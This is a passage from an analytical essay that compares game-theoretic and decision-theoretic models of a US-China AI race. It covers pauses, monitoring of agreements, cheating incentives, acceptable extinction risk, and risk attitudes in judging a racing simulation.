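Let *f* be that chance. Suppose that an American victory is worth 0.855, as in the race, and that otherwise an unhurried China wins, which is worth 0.722. Slowing down is then as good as racing when

*f* × 0.855 + (1 − *f*) × 0.722 = 0.754

This gives an *f* of about 24%. The simulation's arrival dates are so uncertain that an American project expected ten years after an unhurried Chinese one would still finish first about 24% of the time. Other assumptions give a different threshold.

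| Assumptions | Chance of arriving first at which slowing down matches racing |
|---|---|
| Simulation's inputs | 24% |
| Unhurried American victory worth 0.90 instead of 0.855 | 18% |
| Both Chinese futures worth half | 49% |
| Linked arrival dates, American lead of seven months | 55% |
| Linked arrival dates, American lead of one year | 74% |

The 0.90 is only an illustration, because the author ranked an unhurried American victory above a hurried one but did not give it a number. With linked dates, slowing down is harder to justify because racing with a solid lead usually succeeds. Even so, a United States that leads by seven months could slow down by about five months more than China does before racing became the better choice.

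These figures assume that China takes four more years and more care. If it kept its hurried pace, a Chinese victory would be worth only 0.64. With the simulation's inputs, the United States would then need the same 53% chance of winning that it has in a race, unless going slower made its own project safer. The result therefore depends on whether China would slow down too, and why.

### Treating the rival's choice as fixed

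Another reader thought the simulation's whole method was wrong. If both governments believe the world would be better off going slowly, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a calculation that holds the rival's choice fixed will show racing as the better choice for each of them. The reader was thinking of two players who reason alike, so each can expect the other to make the same decision.

In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0. If the rival makes the same choice with probability *q*, the expected payoff is 3*q* for holding back and 2*q* + 4(1 − *q*) for racing. Holding back is therefore better only if the two sides are alike enough that *q* is above 80%.

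Someone else replied that the United States and China are nowhere near copies of each other. Cooperation doesn't require them to be, because governments make many decisions over time and react to what the other side has done. Suppose each side holds back until the other races, and races forever after that. Breaking the arrangement brings 4 once and then 2 in every later round, while keeping it brings 3 each time. If *p* is the chance of another round, restraint pays when

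3 / (1 − *p*) ≥ 4 + 2*p* / (1 − *p*)

which is true if *p* is at least 50%.

The first reader answered that this breaks down if both sides know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the start. Others doubted that real governments reason this way. A government that expects its rival to copy its previous move should cooperate for a while even if the number of rounds is limited. But one participant pointed out that uncertainty about the number of rounds is not enough to sustain cooperation, since the chance of another round has to stay high at every stage.

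Winning a race for a decisive advantage ends the game, so when a rival seems close to winning, another round becomes unlikely and the threat of future punishment loses its force. Repeated play is therefore a better reason to expect cooperation on early, reversible steps than on the final ones. It also allows many stable outcomes, including a permanent race, so two governments could both prefer restraint and still fail to settle on it.

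### When watchful rivals stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a continuous race between two firms, which could also stand for two countries. Each firm advances at the same speed until it chooses to stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. A disaster can end both firms' income for good, but only while at least one of them is extending the frontier. The hazard depends on the level of the more advanced firm.

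Suppose a firm is deciding whether to continue for one more moment while its rival stands still. Continuing raises its income at a proportional rate *g*, with hazard *λ*. Over a short time *dt*, continuing raises all the firm's future income by a fraction *g* · *dt* and destroys all of it with probability *λ* · *dt*. The firm should continue while *g* is larger than *λ* and stop when the two are equal.

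In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, better technology raises a firm's income at a rate of 0.3. When the firms are level, pulling ahead also wins market share, which adds 0.5, so *g* is 0.8. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. The firms stop when

0.2 · e^(0.4*t*) = 0.8

which gives *t* = ln(4) / 0.4 ≈ 3.5, in arbitrary units of time. By then the accumulated hazard is 1.5, and the chance that disaster has already struck is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%. The next table compares this with two other cases, using the same hazard.

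| Who decides | Proportional gain when they stop | Time of stopping | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms, choosing one date together | 0.30 | 1.0 | 22% |
| One firm, with its rival still at the start | 0.43 | 1.9 | 44% |
| Two level firms, each watching the other | 0.80 | 3.5 | 78% |

Firms that choose a date together ignore market share, because one firm's gain is the other's loss. A firm far ahead of its rival already has most of the market, so it gains less from going further than a firm in a close race does. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in every equilibrium, where neither firm would gain by changing its plan alone, the frontier reaches a point between the date a firm far ahead would choose and the date a firm in a close race would choose.

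In this model, the race is certain to end by 3.5 if each firm can immediately see whether the other has stopped. At that point, a firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and find it best to stop too, so neither has to rely on a promise. But observation does not get the firms to stop at 1.0. If one firm stopped then, its rival would carry on and take its customers, because the danger would still be too low to deter a firm with no active competitor.

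The kind of danger also matters. Suppose that a dangerous technology stays dangerous after development ends, as an AI system in use might. Firms then stop only when

*g* ≤ *λ*′ / (*r* + *λ*)

where *λ*′ is the rate at which the hazard is increasing and *r* is the discount rate. In the example, the right-hand side can never reach 0.4, so firms with a gain of 0.8 would never stop. They already live with the danger, and going further adds too little to it.

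Allowing a firm to restart would change the results again. The threat to resume could persuade both firms to stop early, or it could keep them racing past 3.5.

### Slow news and little trust

Suppose instead that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped falls behind, and the risk of disaster remains because its rival is still racing. If the delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. There are still equilibria in which both firms stop, so slow detection does not make this worst outcome inevitable.

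In Fudenberg and Koh's next example, the hazard is constant and disaster strikes after one unit of time on average. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 units on average to arrive. At that limit, news has a one-in-sixteen chance of arriving before disaster. That chance is enough to make stopping as good as racing on, because a safe stop by both firms is worth about eight and a half times as much as racing until disaster. With faster news, each firm would still rather stop second, so the race goes on a little too long, but the excess shrinks as the delay gets shorter.

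Mistrust is more damaging. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival is a type that never stops, whatever it sees. When the average delay is two units, their formulas give three zones.

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Willing firms may both stop at once, or may both race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Willing firms rarely race forever |

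In the middle zone, neither firm will stop first, but both will stop on an agreed date if each expects the other to do so. When a firm sees more than a 17% chance that its rival is willing to stop, stopping first is worth the risk. If that chance is 50%, for example, the probability that two willing firms race forever is at most about 4%. The thresholds are low because racing is certain to end in ruin in this example. A government that thought it could win a race safely would need much more trust in its rival before it would stop.

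Better monitoring can at first make firms less likely to stop, because it makes an agreed date harder to keep. On that date, each firm is tempted to continue until it sees that the other has stopped. Faster news shortens this wait and makes it more tempting, but if both firms wait, neither stops. Suppose there is an 8% chance that the rival is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average to arrive, willing firms can stop together on the agreed date. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, waiting for confirmation is too tempting and stopping first is still too risky, so both race until disaster. Below 0.6 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

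A modest improvement in inspections could therefore undo a pause that both sides would otherwise have kept, while a large improvement would secure it. In this example, a modest improvement can undo the pause only if the chance that the rival is willing lies between about 7% and 12%, and above that range faster news does no harm.

### When shared ruin deters nobody

Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's main model stop earlier when the danger is greater. By contrast, Tan (2026) finds in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not make two states more reluctant to deploy AGI.

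Let *π* be the chance that the system is safe, *V* the value of winning, *D* the cost of ruin to each state, and *I* the cost of deploying. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

Deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Coming second: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The ruin term is the same in both, so it drops out of the comparison. A state deploys if *πV* is larger than *I*, however large *D* is.

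Suppose that a system has an 80% chance of being safe, winning is worth 50, ruin is worth −200 and deployment itself is worth −10. Deploying first is then worth −10 and coming second is worth −40, so each state rushes to deploy, even though both would get 0 if neither did. Tan calls the range of such cases the "suicide region". Deploying is better than neither state deploying only if winning is worth more than 62.5, but a state that fears coming second deploys if winning is worth more than 12.5. If ruin were worth −2,000, the upper threshold would rise to 512.5 and the lower one would stay the same, so the region widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

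A state that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has a further reason to race. If it puts the chance of safety at 85% for its own system and 80% for its rival's, it expects to gain another 0.05 × *D* by going first, where *D* is the loss from catastrophe. That gain is 10 if *D* is 200 and 100 if *D* is 2,000, so the more a state fears catastrophe, the stronger this reason to hurry. Both states may believe that their own system is safer, although at most one can be right.

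Tan proposes changing the payoffs instead of appealing to fear, for example by making the deployer liable for harm or giving the loser part of the prize. In the example where ruin means a loss of 200, the suicide region disappears if the loser gets about 44% of the prize.

The ruin term drops out only because the rival is sure to deploy if the first state waits. If the rival instead deploys with probability *q*, and both states get 0 if neither deploys, waiting is worth −*q*(1 − *π*)*D*. In the example, waiting is then the better choice if *q* is below 25%, or below 92.5% if ruin means a loss of 2,000. When the rival might not deploy, a worse catastrophe makes waiting more attractive, the opposite of Tan's result. If *q* is zero, the comparison is the one Tan uses for nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not strike survives.

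Tan defends the assumption by saying that the model describes a race already under way, in which the opponent keeps accelerating by default. That could fairly describe the last weeks before a rival's launch, but it is a poor guide to decisions made years earlier, when a government might still influence whether its rival races.

### Four possible contests

Roussel and colleagues also assume that a catastrophe would harm both sides, but find that mutual pauses can be stable. In their model, two states each choose once, at the same time, whether to race or pause. Pausing means developing with maximum safety, so even if both pause, one eventually wins. A state that races develops faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1 and, if the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0. A catastrophe is a loss of *C*, which can be larger than 1.

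If two evenly matched states are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence and only one races, the racer wins 82% of the time and has an expected payoff of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). A mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each state, so racing alone is better than a mutual pause only when *C* is below about 1.6. When *C* is above about 8.9, pausing is better even if the other state races. A larger gap between the states changes both thresholds.

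| Leader's chance of winning if both act alike | Mutual pause is stable if *C* is at least | Mutual race is stable if *C* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 70% | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 3.7 | 1.0 |

Roussel and colleagues name the four possible situations. In Preemption only a race is stable, in Safe Harmony only a pause is, and in Trust both are. In Subversion, which occurs in the last row when *C* is between 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the laggard races because it has little other hope of winning. Parity makes a mutual pause possible at the lowest *C*, but it lets a mutual race persist at the highest.

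With the simulation's values, *C* for the United States is about 5.3. This is the gap in value between a safe victory by a hurried China and a catastrophe (0.80), divided by the gap between a safe American victory and a safe Chinese one (0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15). Evenly matched states are then in Trust if China's leaders feel the same way about an American victory. If a safe Chinese victory is worth half as much, *C* drops to about 0.7 and only a race is stable. A mutual pause stops being stable when a safe future led by a hurried China is worth less than about 0.58. People who disagree about how good life would be under Chinese leadership will therefore also disagree about which game the two countries are playing.

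Tan's model and Roussel and colleagues' model both assume that a catastrophe would ruin both sides, but they reach opposite results because they differ on what caution achieves. In Tan's model, waiting changes nothing, because the rival deploys at once with the same risk. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a careful state removes the risk if it wins, and its rival may be careful too. Each state in that model chooses only once, however, so neither can abandon a pause halfway through. Fudenberg and Koh model the race over time and find that whether a rival stops depends on what it can see, how dangerous it thinks the next step is, and whether it trusts the other side to stop.

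### One side slows alone

A company that slows down on its own reduces risk much less than a common rule would. In Gan's model, three racing companies run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If one of them cuts its capability research to almost nothing, the other two reduce the share of their computing power they use for such research from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, compared with 6% if a common rule held all three to the same pace.

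Most of this improvement comes directly from the company that slowed down. If its rivals had not reacted, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%, so their response accounts for only about four of the 18 percentage points. If the commercial prize is worth less than three times what each surviving company has anyway, rivals speed up when one company slows down slightly. A voluntary pledge by all three companies to go at the slower pace would not last, because each would gain by breaking it.

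A leading country may have more effect on its rival, because the rival copies it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's methods. If the leader halts, the follower has less left to copy as it catches up, so it slows down without deciding to and takes 12 months to draw level. Gan derived the 81% from the AI Futures Project's judgment that catching up would take about a year, not from measurement.

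On these assumptions, a 12-month halt by the leader alone cuts the worldwide risk of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a joint pause of the same length cuts it to 27%. If the leader alone halted for longer, the follower would overtake it, while a joint pause of 24 months would cut the risk to 7%. But Gan assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's project. If both projects run to completion, the risk after the 24-month joint pause is 79%.

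How a leader slows down also matters. In Gan's model, a cap on monthly risk and a rule that only older models may help with AI research both make the leader's own project safer but raise the worldwide risk, because the delays come late and let the follower catch up at a dangerous stage.

A joint pause also gets harder to keep over time. Computing power continues to grow, so a country that cheats can catch up faster. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months a year later and 5.7 months after two years, which leaves the other country less time to detect the cheating and respond.

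Gan assigns invented values to the outcomes. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if it is caught and the race resumes. When the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%, cheating is no better on average than pausing. This is enough to deter a government that cares only about the average outcome, although a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time.

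With these values, the necessary monitoring is worth its cost until about month 19. Halving the cost extends this to month 32, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The AI Futures Project's plan for a five-year pause would need much cheaper monitoring or other safeguards. If each country also does matched safety research that the other can verify, the limit moves from month 19 to about month 25.

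### How rivals have responded

The historical evidence is mostly about what happens when one side speeds up. Mateusz, in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, points out that the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki led the Soviet Union to build its own nuclear arsenal. In the space race, the United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly tried to outdo each other. Mateusz expects something similar with AI, because China wants broad strength in the technology and could start a matching project if the United States launched a drive for dominance. A US congressional commission recommended such a drive in 2024, but the journalist Garrison Lovely found that it had cited no evidence that China was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* argues that a race is easy to win while only one side is running, but that winning may start the real race.

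These cases are good evidence that a crash program provokes a response. They are much weaker evidence that slowing down leads a rival to slow down, since a government that hurries out of fear when its rival speeds up might take the lead when its rival slows. In the races to build the bomb and reach space, the side that was behind also did not expect the leader's success to kill everyone.

The AI race accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of extinction, and Tan sees this as support for the bleaker view. But the race would also have accelerated if governments had not believed the warnings, which in Roussel and colleagues' terms would mean they saw *C* as low.

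Company leaders have described their situation as a trust dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh report that at Davos, Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and Amodei agreed. The clearest recent case of a developer slowing down on its own is Anthropic's six-week delay in November, but it is too short and too recent to show whether rivals will follow.

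An article published by Lawfare argues that if the United States and China are neck and neck, they should race less. Roussel and colleagues' thresholds partly support this, because evenly matched states can sustain a mutual pause at a lower *C* than unequal ones. But a close race leaves less room to test how a rival would respond to a pause. On Gan's figures, a leader with a six-month advantage could halt for several months, watch what its rival did, and resume while still ahead. If the two were level, the side that paused would immediately fall behind if its rival kept going.

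## Whether a wider spread of outcomes counts against racing

A common objection to racing is that it gambles with everyone's future, so a higher average isn't enough to justify it. Whether this is right depends on what the numbers assigned to outcomes measure. Suppose a person values a future at 0.5 because they consider it exactly as good as an even chance of a future valued at 1 or one valued at 0. That number already includes their dislike of risk, so subtracting something for variance would count it twice. But if the numbers measure an amount of something, such as years of happy life, a person can reasonably choose a lower average to avoid a bad result. *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing* (niplav, 2024) does not specify which kind of number its simulation uses, so both readings are possible.

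Even on the second reading, a penalty for variance is a poor way to express caution, though there are better reasons to dislike a wide spread. The penalty applies to good surprises as much as bad ones. Suppose a future certain to be worth 0.75 gains a 10% chance of being worth 10 instead. No outcome is worse than before, and the mean rises to 1.675. But the variance rises from 0 to 7.7, so a person who subtracted an eighth of the variance from the mean would reject the improvement.

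### Diminishing returns

One reason is that each addition to an already good future may matter less than the one before. Taking the square root of each value expresses this. It leaves 0 and 1 unchanged but raises 0.75 to about 0.87, so most of the benefit comes from avoiding catastrophe. In the invented example of the two gambles, this reverses the ranking:

Fast option: 0.80 × 1 = 0.80

Slow option: 0.95 × √0.75 ≈ 0.82

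Raising the values to any power below about 0.6 has the same effect.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applied this idea to economic growth. Jones, an economist, asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept for the wealth that AI could bring. The answer depends mainly on curvature, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a curvature of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. At a curvature of 2, the value of a year of life is

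7 − 1/*c*

where *c* is consumption and the present American average is 1. Jones chose the 7 so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today, roughly what Americans' choices about safety imply. Infinite wealth could therefore raise the value of a year only from 6 to 7. That would justify a risk of at most one in seven, and the limit falls to 7.1% because ordinary growth would deliver part of the gain anyway.

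The table gives the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting in Jones's model.

| Curvature | Growth rises from 2% to 10% a year | Consumption becomes infinite at once | Growth rises to 10% and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The last column is so much higher because, in this model, extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. A person who expects AI to make people rich should therefore be far more cautious than one who expects it to help them live longer. Giving more weight to the future widens the difference. At a curvature of 2 and with infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't extend lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. Part of that increase comes from assuming that births continue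 at the same rate, so longer lives also mean a larger population.

Years of life may have diminishing returns too. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Bostrom uses a curvature of 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics, which means the value of a life is the amount of life raised to the power 0.74. Doubling a life then multiplies its value by only about 1.67, so a 50% chance of doubling it is worth less than the life a person already has.

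The curvature of Bostrom's utility function makes his conclusions more cautious but doesn't overturn them. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate, and life that is twice as good after the launch, the best wait grows from 6.7 years to about 8.4, and the risk at launch falls from 25% to 21%. Bostrom's utility function curves far less than Jones's and has no upper limit, so a 1,400-year life is still enormously valuable.

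Jones considers a single planner without rivals. Currie (2026), in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, adds a second developer. In Jones's simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. At a curvature of 1, the planner uses AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three risk of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. In Currie's version, the leader has to use AI so heavily that its rival no longer wants to overtake it. If the leader is 1.8 years ahead and the loser gets 70% of the winner's consumption, the leader uses AI for about 140 years, which lowers humanity's chance of survival from 67% to 25% and leaves even the winner worse off than it would have been without AI.

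The race eventually ends because once people are very rich, they care less about gaining another 30% and more about staying alive. With a curvature of 2, the race ends much sooner, and Currie's formula gives a 12% risk of extinction, compared with 4% for a planner. Diminishing returns therefore make a race much less dangerous in this model, but racing still nearly triples the risk.

A government that dislikes risk also has a special reason to avoid a close race. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, compare it to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might reasonably run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel. Suppose winning is worth 1 to a government and losing is worth 0. If the government maximizes expected value, it should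 prefer any truce worth more than its chance of winning. If it instead values each outcome at the square root of its worth, it should accept a truce worth as little as 0.25 when its chance of winning is 50%, but require at least 0.81 when its chance is 90%. This argument supports a truce that both sides keep, since a runner who stops while the other continues will lose.

### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

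A person can be cautious even when returns do not diminish. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys her two-hundredth new species as much as her first. She can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second offers 50 on average, but choosing the first seems perfectly reasonable.

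The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that permits this choice. It starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds each improvement on it, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. For three outcomes with values *u*₁ < *u*₂ < *u*₃ and probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the risk-weighted value is

*u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂ + *p*₃) · (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*p*₃) · (*u*₃ − *u*₂)

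If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is the ordinary expected value. A cautious person uses a function that reduces most probabilities, such as *r*(*p*) = *p*². Sheila's risky trip is then worth 0.5² × 100 = 25 species, well below 49. Squaring gives the average result of playing a gamble twice and keeping the worse outcome, because the chance that both attempts reach a given level is the square of the chance that a single attempt does.

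Squared probabilities also reverse the ranking of the two invented gambles:

Fast option: 0.80² × 1 = 0.64

Slow option: 0.95² × 0.75 ≈ 0.68

Pettigrew uses Buchak's theory to reach a much more disturbing conclusion. He imagines that humanity has a one-in-a-million chance of a long and wonderful future, a one-in-a-billion chance of an equally long future of misery, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of going extinct within a century. Otherwise, it gets something in between. A charity that helps humanity survive raises the chance of the wonderful future three times as much as the chance of the miserable one, so someone who maximizes expected value should support it.

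Suppose a donor raises probabilities to the power 1.5, and so is cautious enough to prefer a guaranteed 35 species to Sheila's gamble. The chance of the wonderful future gets a weight of one in a billion. The miserable future gets a weight of 1.5 in a billion, although it is a thousand times less likely. The donor should then prefer a charity that brings about a peaceful end to humanity. On Pettigrew's numbers, any power above about 1.08 gives the same result, so the donor needs to be only slightly cautious.

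Pettigrew thinks this may apply even to people who don't mind risk, because they are choosing for others. He describes a climber leading seven others, all roped together, who has to decide without consulting them whether to attempt a dangerous section. Three of the eight would rather go down. He thinks the leader should turn back, and concludes that people who choose for others should give extra weight to the most cautious among them. Under Buchak's stricter principle, a chooser who does not know someone's attitude to risk should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

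Pettigrew acknowledges that many readers will take the conclusion about extinction as proof that something has gone wrong. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) try to find the mistake. They suggest that the climber should turn back to avoid exposing the others to serious harm without their consent, and that this has nothing to do with averaging attitudes to risk. Their explanation also fits other cases. For example, a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who agrees to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient is in general.

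They also argue that future people's attitudes can't guide choices that determine who those people will be. Suppose a woman can have a child now, who would face an uncertain life and grow up cautious, or a different child later, who would have a moderately good life and grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude will favor the choice she didn't make, since the cautious child's favors the safer option and the risk-loving child's favors the gamble. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* presents a related difficulty. Respecting people's attitudes seems to require first working out how each person would judge a gamble, then combining their judgments. No known way of combining them gives acceptable results when different people exist in different outcomes.

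Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give the most practical reply, which applies even to someone who accepts Buchak's theory. A person who fears a long and miserable future can work to prevent it directly, for example by reducing the danger of permanent totalitarianism. Whatever a person's attitude to risk, it is better to replace some chance of misery with an equal chance of a good future than with an equal chance of extinction. Trying to hasten extinction could also make misery more likely, because it would probably require violence.

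These replies undermine the case for extinction but do not show that caution is a mistake. Haggstrom's objection to Bostrom and the consent argument may both count against a race, but if a government holds back while its rival continues, people still face a risk they did not choose.

### Decisions nobody can undo

A wide spread can be a reason to wait even for someone who isn't averse to risk. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck showed in the 1990s that an investor may do better to delay an investment that can't be reversed, because the investor might learn in the meantime that it would be a mistake.

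Suppose a new AI system has a 70% chance of being safe. Launching it is worth 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not, while never launching it is worth 0.4. Launching today therefore has an expected value of 0.70. Now suppose that a year of tests would show whether the system is safe, and that the delay would reduce the value of whatever follows by 5%. The developer launches the system only if it passes:

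0.95 × (0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.4) ≈ 0.78

Waiting is better because the developer can abandon a dangerous system. If the launch were certain to be worth 0.70, there would be nothing to learn, and waiting would yield only 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 0.67. The spread of outcomes makes the information valuable. In this example, waiting is still better with imperfect tests, as long as they catch at least 31% of dangerous systems and never fail a safe one. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that reaches a similar conclusion about powerful new technologies whose harms are partly irreversible.

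A rival can make waiting the worse choice. Suppose the rival might launch an equally dangerous system during the year of tests, and the future is worth 0.8 if that system is safe. A launch by the rival then has an expected value of 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.56. Waiting is still better if the rival's chance of launching is below about 36%, but if the rival is certain to launch, the first developer should launch immediately.

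*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) explains why this differs from ordinary competition. Helen Weeds showed in 2002 that firms racing for a patent may both hold back if the technology is uncertain enough. Waiting protects a firm from its rival's mistake, because the rival loses only its own money, but it doesn't protect a state from a rival's mistake with AI, which could kill everyone. In the example above, though, waiting would still be worthwhile with a 30% chance of a rival launch.

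Withdrawing from the race might also close off every later choice, if a rival could use its victory to set up a permanent dictatorship. A government that wants to keep its options open therefore has reason to stay able to compete while delaying the launch, as in Bostrom's plan to develop the system quickly and pause before deployment.

### The median and the mean

The median ignores how bad the outcomes below it are. Someone who chose by medians because averages seemed too abstract would therefore take a 51% chance of a future worth 1, with extinction otherwise, over a certain future worth 0.99.

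Repeated choices make the problem worse. Suppose a civilization faces a series of gambles, each with an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of extinction. The median outcome of each gamble is success, so a civilization that judged them one at a time by their medians would accept them all. After four gambles, its chance of survival would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and its median outcome would be extinction.

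The mean reflects the chance of extinction, but a few extreme possibilities can dominate it. A one-in-a-million chance of a future worth 10 million adds 10 to the mean, more than all the ordinary considerations in the simulation combined. This often happens with heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are relatively likely. For example, a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 and a spread parameter of 2 has a mean of about 7.4, but only 16% of its outcomes exceed that.

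niplav thought that the value of the future might have heavy tails, but did not know whether they would be on the good side or the bad, and so used normal distributions. The choice matters. Suppose that each good future in the simulation follows a lognormal distribution. Its median is the value niplav gave as the mean, and its spread parameter is the standard deviation niplav gave. Racing still leads, but only by 0.81 to 0.80. If all the spreads double, not racing leads by 1.08 to 1.01, although none of those medians has changed.

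This happens because niplav was less certain about Chinese futures than American ones. A lognormal distribution cannot fall below zero, so extra uncertainty adds more to the good side than to the bad, and ignorance about Chinese rule becomes a reason, though a strange one, to let China win. Anyone who uses heavy-tailed distributions therefore needs some positive evidence for the extreme values. Diminishing returns would weaken the effect, and a ceiling on value like Jones's would prevent very large prizes from dominating the result.

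### When a wide spread is an advantage

Some people argue that a civilization headed for ruin should look for gambles with a wide spread of outcomes. Business founders use similar reasoning when their company is about to run out of money. According to a well-known story, the founder of FedEx took the company's last $5,000 to Las Vegas and won $27,000 at blackjack, enough to cover a $24,000 fuel bill. Such a bet loses money on average, but keeping the $5,000 would not have saved the company.

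The argument depends on having to reach some minimum to survive. A wider spread of outcomes then helps those who would probably fail without it and harms those who would probably succeed. If the minimum is 1 and results follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.6, doubling the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the chance of survival from 2% to 16%. With a mean of 1.4, the same change lowers it from 98% to 84%.

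Without transformative AI, each person now alive is headed for death, like the patient in Bostrom's surgery comparison, but humanity as a whole could last for a very long time. Unless some other danger is likely to destroy it soon, humanity is more like a healthy company, which should not bet everything on one gamble even if the odds are good. The disagreement between person-affecting and impersonal views therefore leads to a disagreement about whether a wide spread of outcomes is welcome.

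The argument does not always favor racing, even for pessimists. If a race is already under way and will almost certainly end in extinction, the long shot might be an agreement with a 5% chance of success. Humanity also can't rely on many separate gambles to average out, as investors can when one company's failure does not destroy the others. If five companies each take an independent 10% risk of destroying everyone, the chance that at least one does so is 41%.

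### The simulation again

In the simulation, racing has a narrower spread of outcomes than leaving the field to China, so aversion to spread favors racing. The next table gives the corrected variances and adds an attempt to create an international project, assuming a 20% chance of success and no return to racing if it fails. It also shows the project itself, assuming both countries join. The last column applies Buchak's rule with squared probabilities.

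| Policy | Mean | Corrected variance | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not racing | 0.72 | 0.264 | 0.43 |
| Racing | 0.75 | 0.226 | 0.49 |
| Trying for a project, 20% chance | 0.77 | 0.228 | 0.51 |
| A project both are certain to join | 0.98 | 0.029 | 0.91 |

Someone who uses the risk-weighted values should be more willing to race than someone who uses the means, because racing leads not racing by 0.06 under the risk-weighted values and by 0.03 under the means. Racing can also add about 5.3 percentage points of danger for each country before it becomes the worse choice, compared with 3.6 under the means. Racing still leads after taking square roots, by 0.80 to 0.78 if every good future is worth exactly its average.

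Linking the two countries' arrival dates would further strengthen the case for racing. In the discussion of *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, the author expected this link to reduce the variance, and it does, from 0.226 to about 0.170.

niplav's confidence in the American future matters more than the attitude to risk. If the American future were as uncertain as one led by a hurried China, with a standard deviation of 0.50 instead of 0.25, racing's risk-weighted lead would shrink from 0.06 to less than 0.01. Aversion to spread would then count against racing, though not quite enough to reverse the result. People who fear that an American winner might abuse its power should therefore not assume that caution favors racing.

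Even with niplav's inputs, someone who cared almost only about avoiding the very worst outcomes would choose not to race. Racing has a slightly higher chance of leading to a future much worse than extinction, because the range of possible futures is widest with a hurried China. The chance of an outcome below −0.5 is about 0.17% with racing and 0.11% without it.

Of the four policies, the international project has by far the narrowest spread of outcomes, but a failed attempt at it leaves the world with the widest. The attempt therefore needs about a 15% chance of success to match racing when probabilities are squared, compared with 12% when only the means are compared.
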